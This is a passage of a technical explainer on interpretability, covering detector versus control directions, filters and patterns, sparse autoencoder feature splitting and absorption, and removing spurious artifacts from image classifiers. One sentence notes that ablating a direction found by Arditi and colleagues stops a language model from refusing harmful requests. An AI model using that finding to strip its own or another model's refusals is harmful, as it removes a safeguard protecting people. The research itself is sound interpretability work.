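A detector in the right place in the model can still have the wrong direction. The simplest case is a linear readout, which computes a score $r \cdot z$ from the activation $z$. The last layer of most classifiers is exactly linear in this way. For two competing classes, $r$ is the difference between their weight vectors, and the score is how far one class leads the other.

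Projecting out a unit direction $v$ replaces $z$ with $z' = z - (v \cdot z)\,v$. The score changes by

$$r \cdot z' - r \cdot z = -(v \cdot z)(r \cdot v)$$

The first factor, $v \cdot z$, is the detector's value on this image. The second, $r \cdot v$, measures how much the readout uses that direction. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, the second factor is zero and the score doesn't change on any image, however good the detector is.

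Here is a small example. Let the artifact be $s = +1$ when present and $s = -1$ when absent, and let $n$ be noise unrelated to it. The activation has two numbers:

$$z = (s + n,\; n)$$

The first number contains the artifact plus noise, and the second contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first gives $s$ exactly, so the direction $(1, -1)$ is a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1.

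Now suppose the readout is $r = (1, 1)$. The score is $s + 2n$, so the classifier does rely on the artifact. Projecting out $(1, -1)$ gives

$$z' = \left(\tfrac{s}{2} + n,\; \tfrac{s}{2} + n\right)$$

and the score is still $s + 2n$. The two numbers are now equal, so their difference no longer reveals anything, but half of the artifact has moved from the first number to the second, where the readout counts it just the same. Recovery is zero.

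Projecting out $(1, 0)$ instead sets the first number to zero. The score becomes $n$, which does not depend on the artifact, so recovery is 1. However, $(1, 0)$ is a worse detector because its output, $s + n$, includes the noise. If $n$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the detector's AUROC is about 0.92. A researcher who ranked the two directions by detection would therefore choose the other one, even though projecting it out does not reduce the artifact's effect on the score.

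The same reasoning gives a formula for recovery. Let $p$ be the change in the activation when the artifact appears. The artifact then changes the score by $r \cdot p$, which is the classifier's reliance on it. After the projection, the artifact changes the score by $r \cdot p - (v \cdot p)(r \cdot v)$, so the share removed is

$$R = \frac{(v \cdot p)(r \cdot v)}{r \cdot p}$$

A detector needs a large $v \cdot p$ compared with the noise along $v$, but detection does not constrain $r \cdot v$. If $v$ points along $p$, $R$ is exactly 1 for any linear readout that relies on the artifact, which is why $(1, 0)$ worked.

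Recovery can also be negative. With the readout $r = (1, 2)$, the original score is $s + 3n$. Projecting out the perfect detector changes it to $1.5s + 3n$, which increases the artifact's influence by 50%. This happens because the ablation adds part of the artifact to the second number, which this readout weights twice as heavily as the first.

Most detectors will fall between these extremes. Suppose each of the two numbers also has independent noise with the same variance as the shared noise. Subtracting the whole second number would then add as much noise as it cancels, and the best linear detector becomes $(1, -0.5)$. Projecting out this direction gives a recovery of 0.4 for the readout $(1, 1)$.

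The formula is exact only for a linear readout. If several layers follow the ablation, the gradient of the score can replace $r$, but the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and removing a whole direction may not be a small change.

### Filters and patterns

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues described this problem for researchers who interpret the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. They distinguished a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a *pattern*, the way the signal appears in the data. In the example, $(1, -1)$ is the filter and $(1, 0)$ is the pattern. The filter has a weight on the second number, which the artifact never affects, because that number helps cancel noise.

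If $t$ records whether the artifact is present, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

where the covariance measures how each number in the activation varies with the artifact. When the artifact is either present or absent, this points from the average activation without it to the average activation with it. If the filter $w$ comes from ordinary least squares, the two are related by

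$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. To turn a filter into a pattern, then, you multiply it by $\Sigma$.

This is easy to check on the example. If the artifact is present in half the images, $s$ has variance 1. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of $n$. Then

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \\ \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

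as it should be. Filter and pattern point the same way only if multiplying by $\Sigma$ leaves the filter's direction unchanged. That holds when the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is a lot to ask of a neural network.

The filter also depends on the units of the activation. Multiplying the activation's first number by 1,000 changes the perfect filter to $(0.001, -1)$, which points almost entirely along the number that the artifact does not affect. The pattern becomes $(1000, 0)$ and still points in the right direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, scaling any coordinate up by any factor scales its pattern entry up and its filter weight down by that factor. Rescaling the activations before fitting a probe helps, but researchers often skip this step.

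The pattern has its own weakness, because the formula picks up everything that varies with the artifact in the chosen images. Suppose that $n$ is lesion size, and that rulers appear more often next to large lesions, so that $s$ and $n$ have a covariance of 0.5. The difference between the averages now points along $(1.5, 0.5)$. Projecting this out turns the score $s + 2n$ into $-0.2s + 0.4n$. The ruler now counts slightly in the opposite direction, and the weight on lesion size has fallen from 2 to 0.4. The same weakness appeared in the timestamp test, where an importance score based on the difference between averages stayed at about 9% for an artifact the network could not have learned to use.

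Paired images solve this particular problem. If the same lesion appears with and without the ruler, subtracting one activation from the other cancels lesion size and leaves only the artifact's effect. Fel and colleagues' background direction has this advantage because it came from birds shown on both backgrounds.

It is also possible to give each direction the job it is good at. Use the filter to measure how much of the artifact is in this image, then subtract that amount along the pattern:

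$$z' = z - (w \cdot z)\,a = (n,\; n)$$

The score is now $2n$, so the artifact is gone and the rest of the score is intact, whereas projecting out the pattern alone left only $n$. The full correction needs an accurate filter and an accurate pattern. A more drastic option is to erase every linear detector of the artifact. The score from a linear readout is also a linear function of the activation, so it could then no longer detect the artifact either.

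### Correcting classifiers with one direction or the other

Pahde and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in real image networks. They inserted a timestamp into 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in a dataset used to estimate children's bone age. Because they had inserted the artifacts themselves, they could find the true direction for any image by comparing its activation with and without the artifact.

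In a network called VGG16, the weights of a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) were better than the difference between averages at telling images with the artifact from images without it, but the difference between averages was closer to the true direction at all 13 layers tested. The same was true on a third dataset, of artificial birds.

They then used each direction to correct the classifiers through a short round of extra training that penalized any change in the score along that direction. The methods differed only in the direction and in the strength of the penalty, which they tuned separately for each method. The table shows accuracy on a test set with the artifact in every image. Recovery is measured relative to the uncorrected network's accuracy on clean images.

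| Artifact | Network | Clean, uncorrected | With artifact, uncorrected | Corrected with filter | Corrected with pattern | Recovery, filter | Recovery, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | VGG16 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Timestamp | ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Timestamp | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
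| Brightness | VGG16 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Brightness | ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Brightness | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The pattern did better than the filter in five of the six cases, and the difference was very large for the timestamp in VGG16. The pattern also did better on a second measure, the share of relevance that falls on the timestamp area when each prediction is traced back to the pixels. That share was 62% before the correction, 55% after correction with the filter, and 26% after correction with the pattern.

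The exception is brightness in ResNet18, where Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the artifact's direction. This is the weakness of patterns described above. In EfficientNet-B0, even the better direction recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

The corrections also sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images, and neither pattern nor filter directions were reliably safer. In ResNet18, the pattern correction for the timestamp lowered clean accuracy from 0.84 to 0.76. In VGG16, the filter correction for brightness lowered it from 0.78 to 0.69, while the pattern correction did not lower it.

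For real band-aids, the choice made little difference to accuracy in ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. Uncorrected accuracy was only about five percentage points lower with band-aids than without, so there was little to recover. The test images were also imperfect because the team had to cut band-aids out of some photographs automatically and paste them onto others.

A wrong direction can distort a test of reliance as well as a correction. One common test measures how the classifier's score changes for a small step along the concept direction. In a two-dimensional simulation, Pahde and colleagues built a classifier that ignored the concept. The pattern correctly gave zero sensitivity, while the filter gave a positive or negative value depending on the angle of the unrelated noise. Filters can also understate reliance. Pahde and colleagues trained three networks on artificial birds whose classes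 differed in exactly one reliable feature, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, so the networks had to use it. The pattern gave the maximum score for this reliance in all three networks, but the filters did so only in ResNet18.

Pahde and colleagues point out that filters are still the better choice when the only aim is to detect an artifact. For example, a hospital that wants to flag photographs containing rulers should use the best detector it can train.

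### Perfect detection without control in a language model

Classifier studies seldom compare a direction that detects something with a separately built direction that controls it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for text generation. The paper is a preprint from the company Alomana, and most of its experiments use only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

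Galeone and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google language model whose activations are vectors of 2,304 numbers. When asked about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated these questions from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000.

Several ways of using this signal failed. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and on none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not make the model refuse more often, and it spoiled two answers to real questions. Ablating the 500 neurons in one layer that best separated the two kinds of question also changed nothing. Steering along the difference between the average activations, which also had an AUROC of 1.000, made the model refuse less. This is like the readout $(1, 2)$ in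 the earlier example, where the detector's direction had the opposite sign from what its detection score would suggest.

The failed ablation is the weakest of these results. A model that usually makes up an answer hardly relies on its internal signal that the name is invented, so removing that signal could change little. The failed amplification is more informative, because the feature was a good detector and amplifying it still did not produce the behavior.

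Galeone and colleagues then measured the angle between a detection direction and a control direction. A language model has a vector of output weights for each word, and adding that vector to the last activation makes the word more likely. To get the detection direction, they averaged the vectors of five cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for five confident ones, such as "Paris". They built the control direction the same way, from words that begin refusals and words that begin compliant answers. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When the detector built from average activations was used instead, the cosine was −0.06. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

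The paper makes much of the small positive value, since it ranged only from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. But the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

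So the cosine may mostly reflect the choice of words, and its consistency across models may reflect the use of the same word lists for each. That would not affect the steering experiments, but it weakens the claim that these models acquire the angle in training.

Adding the word-based detector to the activations did reduce made-up answers, from about 70% to about 40%, with no refusals on 50 real questions. Galeone and colleagues also tried rotating the detector 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On 30 new questions with plausible-sounding invented facts, the rotated detector raised refusals from 13% to 60%. However, they did not run the unrotated detector on those questions. In an earlier trial with 20 questions, the unrotated detector had produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, so the rotation may have contributed very little.

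One direction both detected and controlled a different behavior. When asked for data in JSON format, the model always wrapped it in code-block markers. Galeone and colleagues took the output weights for JSON's opening brace and subtracted those for the marker. This direction separated activations that led to wrapped output from those that led to clean output, and adding it in the late layers removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions of the same size had any effect. Other researchers have found similar cases. Arditi and colleagues, for example, found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and ablating that direction stops a language model from refusing.

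Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine, though it takes only seconds to compute, does not distinguish the two situations. When they built a formatting detector from average activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled the formatting, as with invented names. The cosine for formatting looks perfect only if you use the same vector for both directions. Another model, Llama 3.2-1B, had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented thing. The two detectors of invented names also had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, although both separated the questions almost perfectly, so there is no single detection direction to compare with the control direction.

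Reversing the test to measure how well the *controlling* direction detects did reveal a difference. The direction that controlled formatting had an AUROC of about 1 for detecting formatting, while the refusal direction had an AUROC of only about 0.7 for detecting invented names. But you can run this test only after you have found a direction that controls the output, and a search by detection score may never find one.

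## Sparse autoencoder features that capture only part of an artifact

Ablating an SAE feature for rulers may leave most of the ruler's effect on the classifier's predictions in place, even if the classifier uses that feature's direction. Other features and the SAE's reconstruction error can carry the rest of the information about the ruler.

### Dividing an artifact's effect among features

For a linear readout $r$, putting the SAE's formula for $z$ into the score $r \cdot z$ gives

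$$r \cdot z = \sum_j a_j(z)\,(r \cdot n_j) + r \cdot b + r \cdot \varepsilon(z)$$

Now take one image with and without the ruler, and write $\Delta$ for the change that the ruler causes. The constant $b$ is the same in both images, so it cancels. If $k$ is the chosen feature, then

$$r \cdot \Delta z = \Delta a_k\,(r \cdot n_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} \Delta a_j\,(r \cdot n_j) + r \cdot \Delta\varepsilon$$

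The left side is the classifier's reliance on the ruler, and the right side divides that reliance into the shares due to the chosen feature, the other features and the error.

In the earlier image, the correct class leads by 1.0 without the ruler, and the ruler shifts the score by 3.0 towards the wrong class. Suppose the chosen feature carries 0.9 of this shift, four related features together carry 1.5, and the error carries the remaining 0.6. Suppose also that all five features are inactive when there is no ruler.

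| Features ablated | Effect removed | Effect left | Lead of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| The chosen feature | 0.9 (30%) | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| All five | 2.4 (80%) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Ablating only the chosen feature leaves the prediction wrong. Ablating all five features corrects it, but 0.6 of the artifact's effect remains because it lies in the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which feature ablation doesn't remove. On an image where the correct class leads by only 0.5 without the artifact, ablating all five would still leave the prediction wrong.

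Detection scores do not reflect any of this. Each of the five features could have an AUROC of 1 by being active on every ruler image and no others.

Ablating the chosen feature from the reconstruction would also remove the 0.6 due to reconstruction error, so without a correction the feature would seem to account for half the effect instead of 30%.

These shares add up exactly only when the readout is linear. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated related SAE features in a network trained on single-cell gene activity and measured the effect on features in a later layer. Ablating two features together had 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 59%. The test covered only eight groups of three, and the network isn't an image classifier, but the result is a good reason to ablate the whole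 group in one run instead of adding up single ablations.

### Feature splitting

An SAE can have five ruler features instead of one because of feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary gets several in a larger one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. This leaves no feature for punctuation in general, although the network may use that general concept.

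Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a split of this kind in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2-2B. One feature was active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". To find such splits, they trained a probe on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. A large jump in the probe's performance after adding a feature suggests that the feature is another piece of the same concept.

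They point out that a split like this need not be a problem for interpretation, since both features are easy to identify. It is more of a problem for removal, because ablating the lowercase feature does not remove the feature for capital letters.

In images, an SAE feature can also cover only part of the region a concept occupies. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) describes features with holes in the middle of the object they should cover, and SAEs that assign neighboring patches of one region to different features. Ablating a "water" feature with such holes would remove the water signal from some patches of a lake and leave it in others.

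They trace part of the problem to how SAEs are trained. The usual training objective treats every patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches would not change the loss. The loss therefore does not favor using the same feature across a whole lake. Another cause is the fixed limit on how many features can be active, because under that limit the dictionary that reconstructs activations best may have features that mix pieces of several concepts.

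One alternative splits each patch's feature activations into a smooth part and a local part. Training penalizes differences between neighboring patches in the smooth part, while the local part handles edges and small objects. On synthetic data, where the true concepts were known, this split improved concept recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On activations from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, the features also matched concepts better, but the reconstructions got worse, mainly in fine spatial detail. The method could therefore be a poor choice for a small artifact such as a ruler's tick marks, which might end up in the reconstruction error.

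### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one concept implies another, as "harbor" implies "water". The SAE may learn a water feature that is active on lakes, rivers and beaches but not on harbors, and a harbor feature whose direction includes the water direction. The missing harbors are easy to overlook because the water feature looks correct on almost every image where it is active.

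The penalty on feature activity causes this. Let $p$ be the direction for water and $c$ the direction for what is specific to harbors, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A harbor image has the activation $p + c$. With one feature for each direction, both features must be active at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single feature with direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the activation equally well at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training therefore favors the single feature, which has the lower penalty.

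Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic activations made from four known features. When the four appeared independently, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When the second feature appeared only together with the first, the SAE's version of the first switched off whenever the second was present, and its direction for the second became the sum of the two features' directions.

They also traced a case in Gemma 2-2B by asking the model for the first letter of various words. One SAE feature seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it was inactive on "short", a word the model could spell. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first feature usually was on other words,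 so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it hurt the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature did. After they removed the probe's direction from this feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption barely lowers a detection score. Suppose that harbors make up 5% of the water images, and that the water feature is active on all the other water images but never on harbors or land. Its AUROC is then $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$. But ablating the feature changes nothing on harbor images, so if a classifier gets many landbirds wrong because they were photographed in harbors, the ablation won't correct those errors.

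Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to fix it. Sparser SAEs tended to have first-letter features that were rarely wrong when active but missed many words, while features in denser SAEs tended to miss fewer words but be wrong more often. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe.

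*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test for absorption to families of concepts and distinguishes partial from full absorption. In full absorption, all of a concept's main features are essentially inactive and a single other feature supplies at least 40% of the concept's signal. Partial absorption probably causes more trouble for anyone ablating an artifact, because the main feature is still active on the image, so ablating it seems to work.

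Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something slightly different, in which a family of related concepts collapses into one shared direction. They calculated when this becomes the cheapest option for an SAE. Say that $k$ members of the family are active together, that each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, and that every active feature costs $\lambda$. Using one feature instead of $k$ saves $\lambda(k-1)$ but adds a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so collapsing is cheaper when

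$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

On synthetic data, this formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 cases tested. If an SAE for skin photographs merged rulers, stickers and pen marks into one "clinical object" feature, anything specific to rulers would end up in the reconstruction error.

### Structured reconstruction error

If the error were random noise, it would carry hardly any of the artifact's effect. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the error behaves like noise in three language models, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the original activation. On unseen activations, the map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

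The SAEs consistently missed the same kinds of content, and larger SAEs did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

The part of the error that the linear map could predict shrank as dictionaries grew, as would happen if it contained features that the SAE had not yet learned. The rest stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active features was held fixed. A larger dictionary may therefore pick up some of a missing artifact, but probably not all of it. Engels and colleagues also tested how each part of the error affected the model's output, and found that both increased prediction loss in proportion to their size.

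These results come from language models, and the error of an image SAE could contain a larger or smaller share of an artifact's effect. With paired images, this share is easy to measure at the last layer by calculating $r \cdot \Delta\varepsilon$. The usual measure of SAE quality, the share of variance explained, is a poor substitute. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance can miss a ruler completely if the ruler accounts for less than 1% of the variance, and the readout may still give that small part a large weight.

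### Weak control by single features in an aircraft classifier

Sharma's aircraft study compares ablating a feature with blurring the part of the image where that feature is most active. The classifier distinguishes 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features by eye, for parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, the tests used the 50 image patches where it was most active. The table shows averages over the eight features.

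| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's score | Same intervention on a random feature or region | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature at one location | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur a 3×3 block of patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22% |

Suppressing a feature at one location had a tiny effect partly because the network averages over all 49 locations before making its decision, which dilutes any change at a single one. Suppressing the feature everywhere avoids this dilution, but the effect was still only about a fifth as large as that of blurring one patch and about a fiftieth as large as that of blurring the larger block. Most of what the blur removed must therefore have reached the classifier through something other than the selected feature.

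The strongest of the eight features was for the wing and engine area of the Boeing 747. When Sharma suppressed it everywhere, the correct class's score fell by only 0.237.

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of blurring, because a blurred image is unlike anything in the training data, and blurring a random 3×3 block lowered the score by 1.074. The random features are also a weak control, since most of them were probably inactive. Neither problem changes the main result that the regions affected the classifier's score and single features within them hardly did. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence is spread over several features and locations. This is more likely than a large reconstruction error, since the SAE explained 99.78% of the variance in the activations. Sharma suggests ablating groups of related features next.

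However, landing gear and cabin windows are core evidence for recognizing an aircraft. Nobody had planted an artifact, and the ablations weren't meant to correct a mistake by the classifier. The study is therefore evidence that single features have weak control, but it does not show whether ablating a group of features would repair a biased classifier.

### Features from different training runs

Because SAEs start from random values, two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different dictionaries. If the "water" feature captures a different part of the background in each run, the result of ablating it depends partly on those starting values.

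*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs in each of three settings. It paired each sampled feature with one in another SAE so that the paired directions agreed as closely as possible overall. It then ablated the two features in each pair separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

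| Setting | Pairs that passed, out of 2,560 |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when the researcher shuffled the pairs among trained features, so the features that passed were capturing something real in the encoder. But in two of the three settings, most features had no counterpart with the same effect. The wide range of pass rates is hard to explain because the settings differ in several ways at once. For example, the layer-6 SAEs used an average of 552 active features per patch, compared with 76 in the setting with the highest pass rate.

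Two features can point the same way and still have different effects, because they may be active on different patches. The study measures the mismatch at the edited layer as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations across patches, and $r$ is here the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose the directions are identical and the strengths are equal, so $c = r = 1$, but $\rho$ is only 0.8. The mismatch is then 0.4, well above the limit of 0.25 that corresponds to passing. This cheap calculation was wrong about the final outcome for no more than 34 pairs in any setting.

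Simple splitting, in which one SAE's feature corresponds to several in another, accounts for few of the failures. If it accounted for many, combinations of features should often reproduce the original ablation where single matches fail. In the third setting, sums of up to eight features passed 1,795 pairs and fitted weighted sums of the whole dictionary passed 1,852, compared with 1,790 for single matches. The other settings were similar. Absorption could be responsible for more of the failures, because it changes where a feature is active in ways that a fixed weighted sum may not be able to undo, but the study did not test for it.

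The experiments used general-purpose encoders and ordinary features, and didn't include a classifier or an artifact. However, the pass rates were almost the same (13% to 69%) for the single vector per image that a classifier would normally receive. Anyone who ablates an artifact feature and sees little change should probably repeat the test with SAEs from other training runs before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

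### A classifier whose scores divide exactly

*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) avoids the reconstruction error by using a classifier whose scores are sums of concept contributions. It reads all 12 layers of a frozen vision encoder and learns 12 concepts at each, 144 in total. The concepts have no predefined meaning. Each concept $u$ has a presence $g_u$ between 0 and 1 on a given image and adds $g_u W_{uk}$ to the score of class $k$, where the weight $W_{uk}$ is never negative.

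The method then groups the concepts into four to six axes. Each axis has two poles, which generally favor different diagnoses. If $\pi_{uj}$ is the fraction of concept $u$ assigned to axis $j$, the axis contributes

$$s_{jk} = \sum_u \pi_{uj}\, g_u W_{uk}, \qquad \sum_j \pi_{uj} = 1$$

Each concept's fractions add up to 1, so the axis contributions plus a constant exactly equal the class score, with no error term in which an artifact could remain.

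To test this, Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on skin images during training. In the strong version, the dot appeared on 90% of melanomas and 5% of other lesions. In the weak version, it was smaller and appeared on 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions. They showed the trained classifier each test image with and without the dot, and measured how much of the increase in melanoma evidence came from each axis.

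It took 12 concepts to account for 80% of the dot's evidence, and the strongest held less than 10%. Two training runs shared few of these concepts. Among the axes, by contrast, a single pole held most of the evidence.

The team removed the axis by fixing its contribution at its training average and readjusting the class constants. The main test used images of the other classes with the dot added, where it misleads the classifier. Recovery in the table is relative to a model trained without dots, which scored 84.9% on this kind of test. Accuracy is averaged over the classes.

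| | Strong dot | Weak dot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dot's evidence on one pole | 83% | 74% |
| Accuracy with misleading dots | 58.1% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy after removing the axis | 78.0% | 80.5% |
| Recovery | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Change in accuracy on images without dots | +1.6 points | +1.2 points |

Removing the best of the other axes lowered accuracy with misleading dots by 1.2 and 0.6 points on average, so the improvement was specific to the axis that carried the dot. The weak dot's recovery was well below its 74% share of the evidence, but the accuracy recovered need not match the share of the score removed.

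For comparison, the team also fitted small SAEs with six features to the same 144 concepts. These left between 34% and 50% of the lead between classes unexplained. Two of them left 41% and 50% unexplained even though they captured more than 90% as much of the variation in the concepts as six components of principal component analysis, a standard linear summary. A large error is expected with such a small dictionary, but the result confirms that an SAE can describe activations well and still miss much of what decides the class.

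This is strong evidence that an artifact's effect can be concentrated and removed. However, DDxBasis is a new classifier trained to have this structure, so it doesn't help someone repair an existing one. A bright green dot is also an easy target, and the team located its axis using pairs of images with and without it. The team also studied a real artifact, the position in which a chest X-ray was taken. They found two axes that tracked it and showed that the classifier relied on it, but they left the repair to future work.

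The 12 concepts that carried most of the dot's evidence came from all 12 layers. DDxBasis can remove them together because every layer's evidence goes directly into the final sum. In an ordinary classifier, each layer passes its output to the next, and an SAE trained on one layer covers only that layer.

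## How an artifact's influence spreads through a network's layers

In an ordinary classifier, the signal from a ruler can start in one corner of the activations and spread to other positions in later layers. If a researcher ablates only the ruler's position after the signal has spread, the copies at other positions remain.

### From one position to the rest of the network

A convolutional network computes each position in a layer from a small neighborhood in the layer before. With the common 3×3 neighborhood, an artifact at a single position can affect a 3×3 square after one layer, a 5×5 square after two and a 7×7 square after three. The network also shrinks its grid of positions several times before the output. After each reduction, one step on the grid covers more of the original picture, so the artifact's influence can spread faster.

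In a vision transformer, attention lets every patch draw on every other patch from the first block onwards, rather than only on a neighborhood that grows with depth. The CLS token, which is used to make the prediction, can also draw on every patch. Each block adds the result of attention to each token's existing representation, so removing an artifact from its original patches afterwards does not remove any information about it that has already been copied to other tokens.

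Here is a simplified example. A ruler covers one patch and raises the wrong class's score by 3.0, entirely through CLS. The first three blocks copy 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6 of this effect into CLS. A researcher replaces the ruler's patch with ruler-free activations at different points:

| Point of replacement | Effect already in CLS | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 0 | 3.0 (100%) |
| After block 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 (60%) |
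| After block 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 (20%) |
| After block 3 | 3.0 | 0 (0%) |

A probe on the ruler's patch could detect the ruler perfectly in every row. Real networks also copy information between patches, and their blocks transform signals instead of adding fixed amounts, so we can only find out how fast control disappears by measuring it.

### Replacing the artifact's activations layer by layer

Wang and Lu designed Inference Dynamics to make this measurement. It works as follows:

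1. Take an image $x$ and a paired image $x'$ that lacks the artifact but is otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Run the classifier on both, and store the activations at each layer $l$. Call them $z_l^+$ with the artifact and $z_l^-$ without it.
3. At one layer, overwrite the positions that the artifact covers with their values from the paired image, and leave all other positions alone.
4. Run the remaining layers and record the class scores. Then start again from the stored activations and do the same at the next layer.

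If the mask $M_l$ is 1 at the artifact's positions and 0 elsewhere, the altered activation is

$$\tilde z_l = (1 - M_l) \odot z_l^+ + M_l \odot z_l^-$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts for the original image, $s_c$ its score, and $\tilde s_{c,l}$ its score after the replacement at layer $l$. *Withdrawability* is

$$W_l = \frac{s_c(x) - \tilde s_{c,l}}{s_c(x) - s_c(x')}$$

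Withdrawability is a recovery score with the paired image as the reference. Suppose the predicted class scores 4.2 on the original image and 1.2 on the paired one. If an early replacement lowers the score to 1.5, withdrawability is (4.2 − 1.5)/(4.2 − 1.2) = 0.9. If a late replacement lowers it only to 3.9, withdrawability is 0.1. Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the artifact from the image lowered the score by at least 0.5, so the classifier relied on the artifact in every pair and the denominator is never close to zero.

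*Locality* measures how much of the difference between the two runs still lies at the artifact's own positions:

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_u M_l(u)\,\lVert z_l^+(u) - z_l^-(u)\rVert}{\sum_u \lVert z_l^+(u) - z_l^-(u)\rVert}$$

The sums run over all positions $u$, including CLS in a transformer. If the differences add up to 6 inside the mask and 4 outside it, locality is 0.6. Locality includes every difference, whether or not the readout uses it, so locality alone can't show control.

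Wang and Lu say that "evidence lock-in" has begun when withdrawability falls to 0.2 or less and stays there for at least three layers in a row, which means the artifact's original positions no longer control most of its effect.

They also needed a measure for corrections that change the whole prediction. The *normalized cue residual* (NCR) compares class probabilities, with $p^+$ for the original image, $p^-$ for the paired image and $p^{\text{cor}}$ for the corrected classifier:

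$$\text{NCR} = \frac{\text{JS}(p^{\text{cor}}, p^-)}{\text{JS}(p^+, p^-)}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If the divergence from the artifact-free prediction is 0.20 for the original prediction and 0.03 for the corrected one, the residual is 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15. A lower residual means the correction removed more of the artifact's effect.

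### Loss of local control on Waterbirds and UrbanCars

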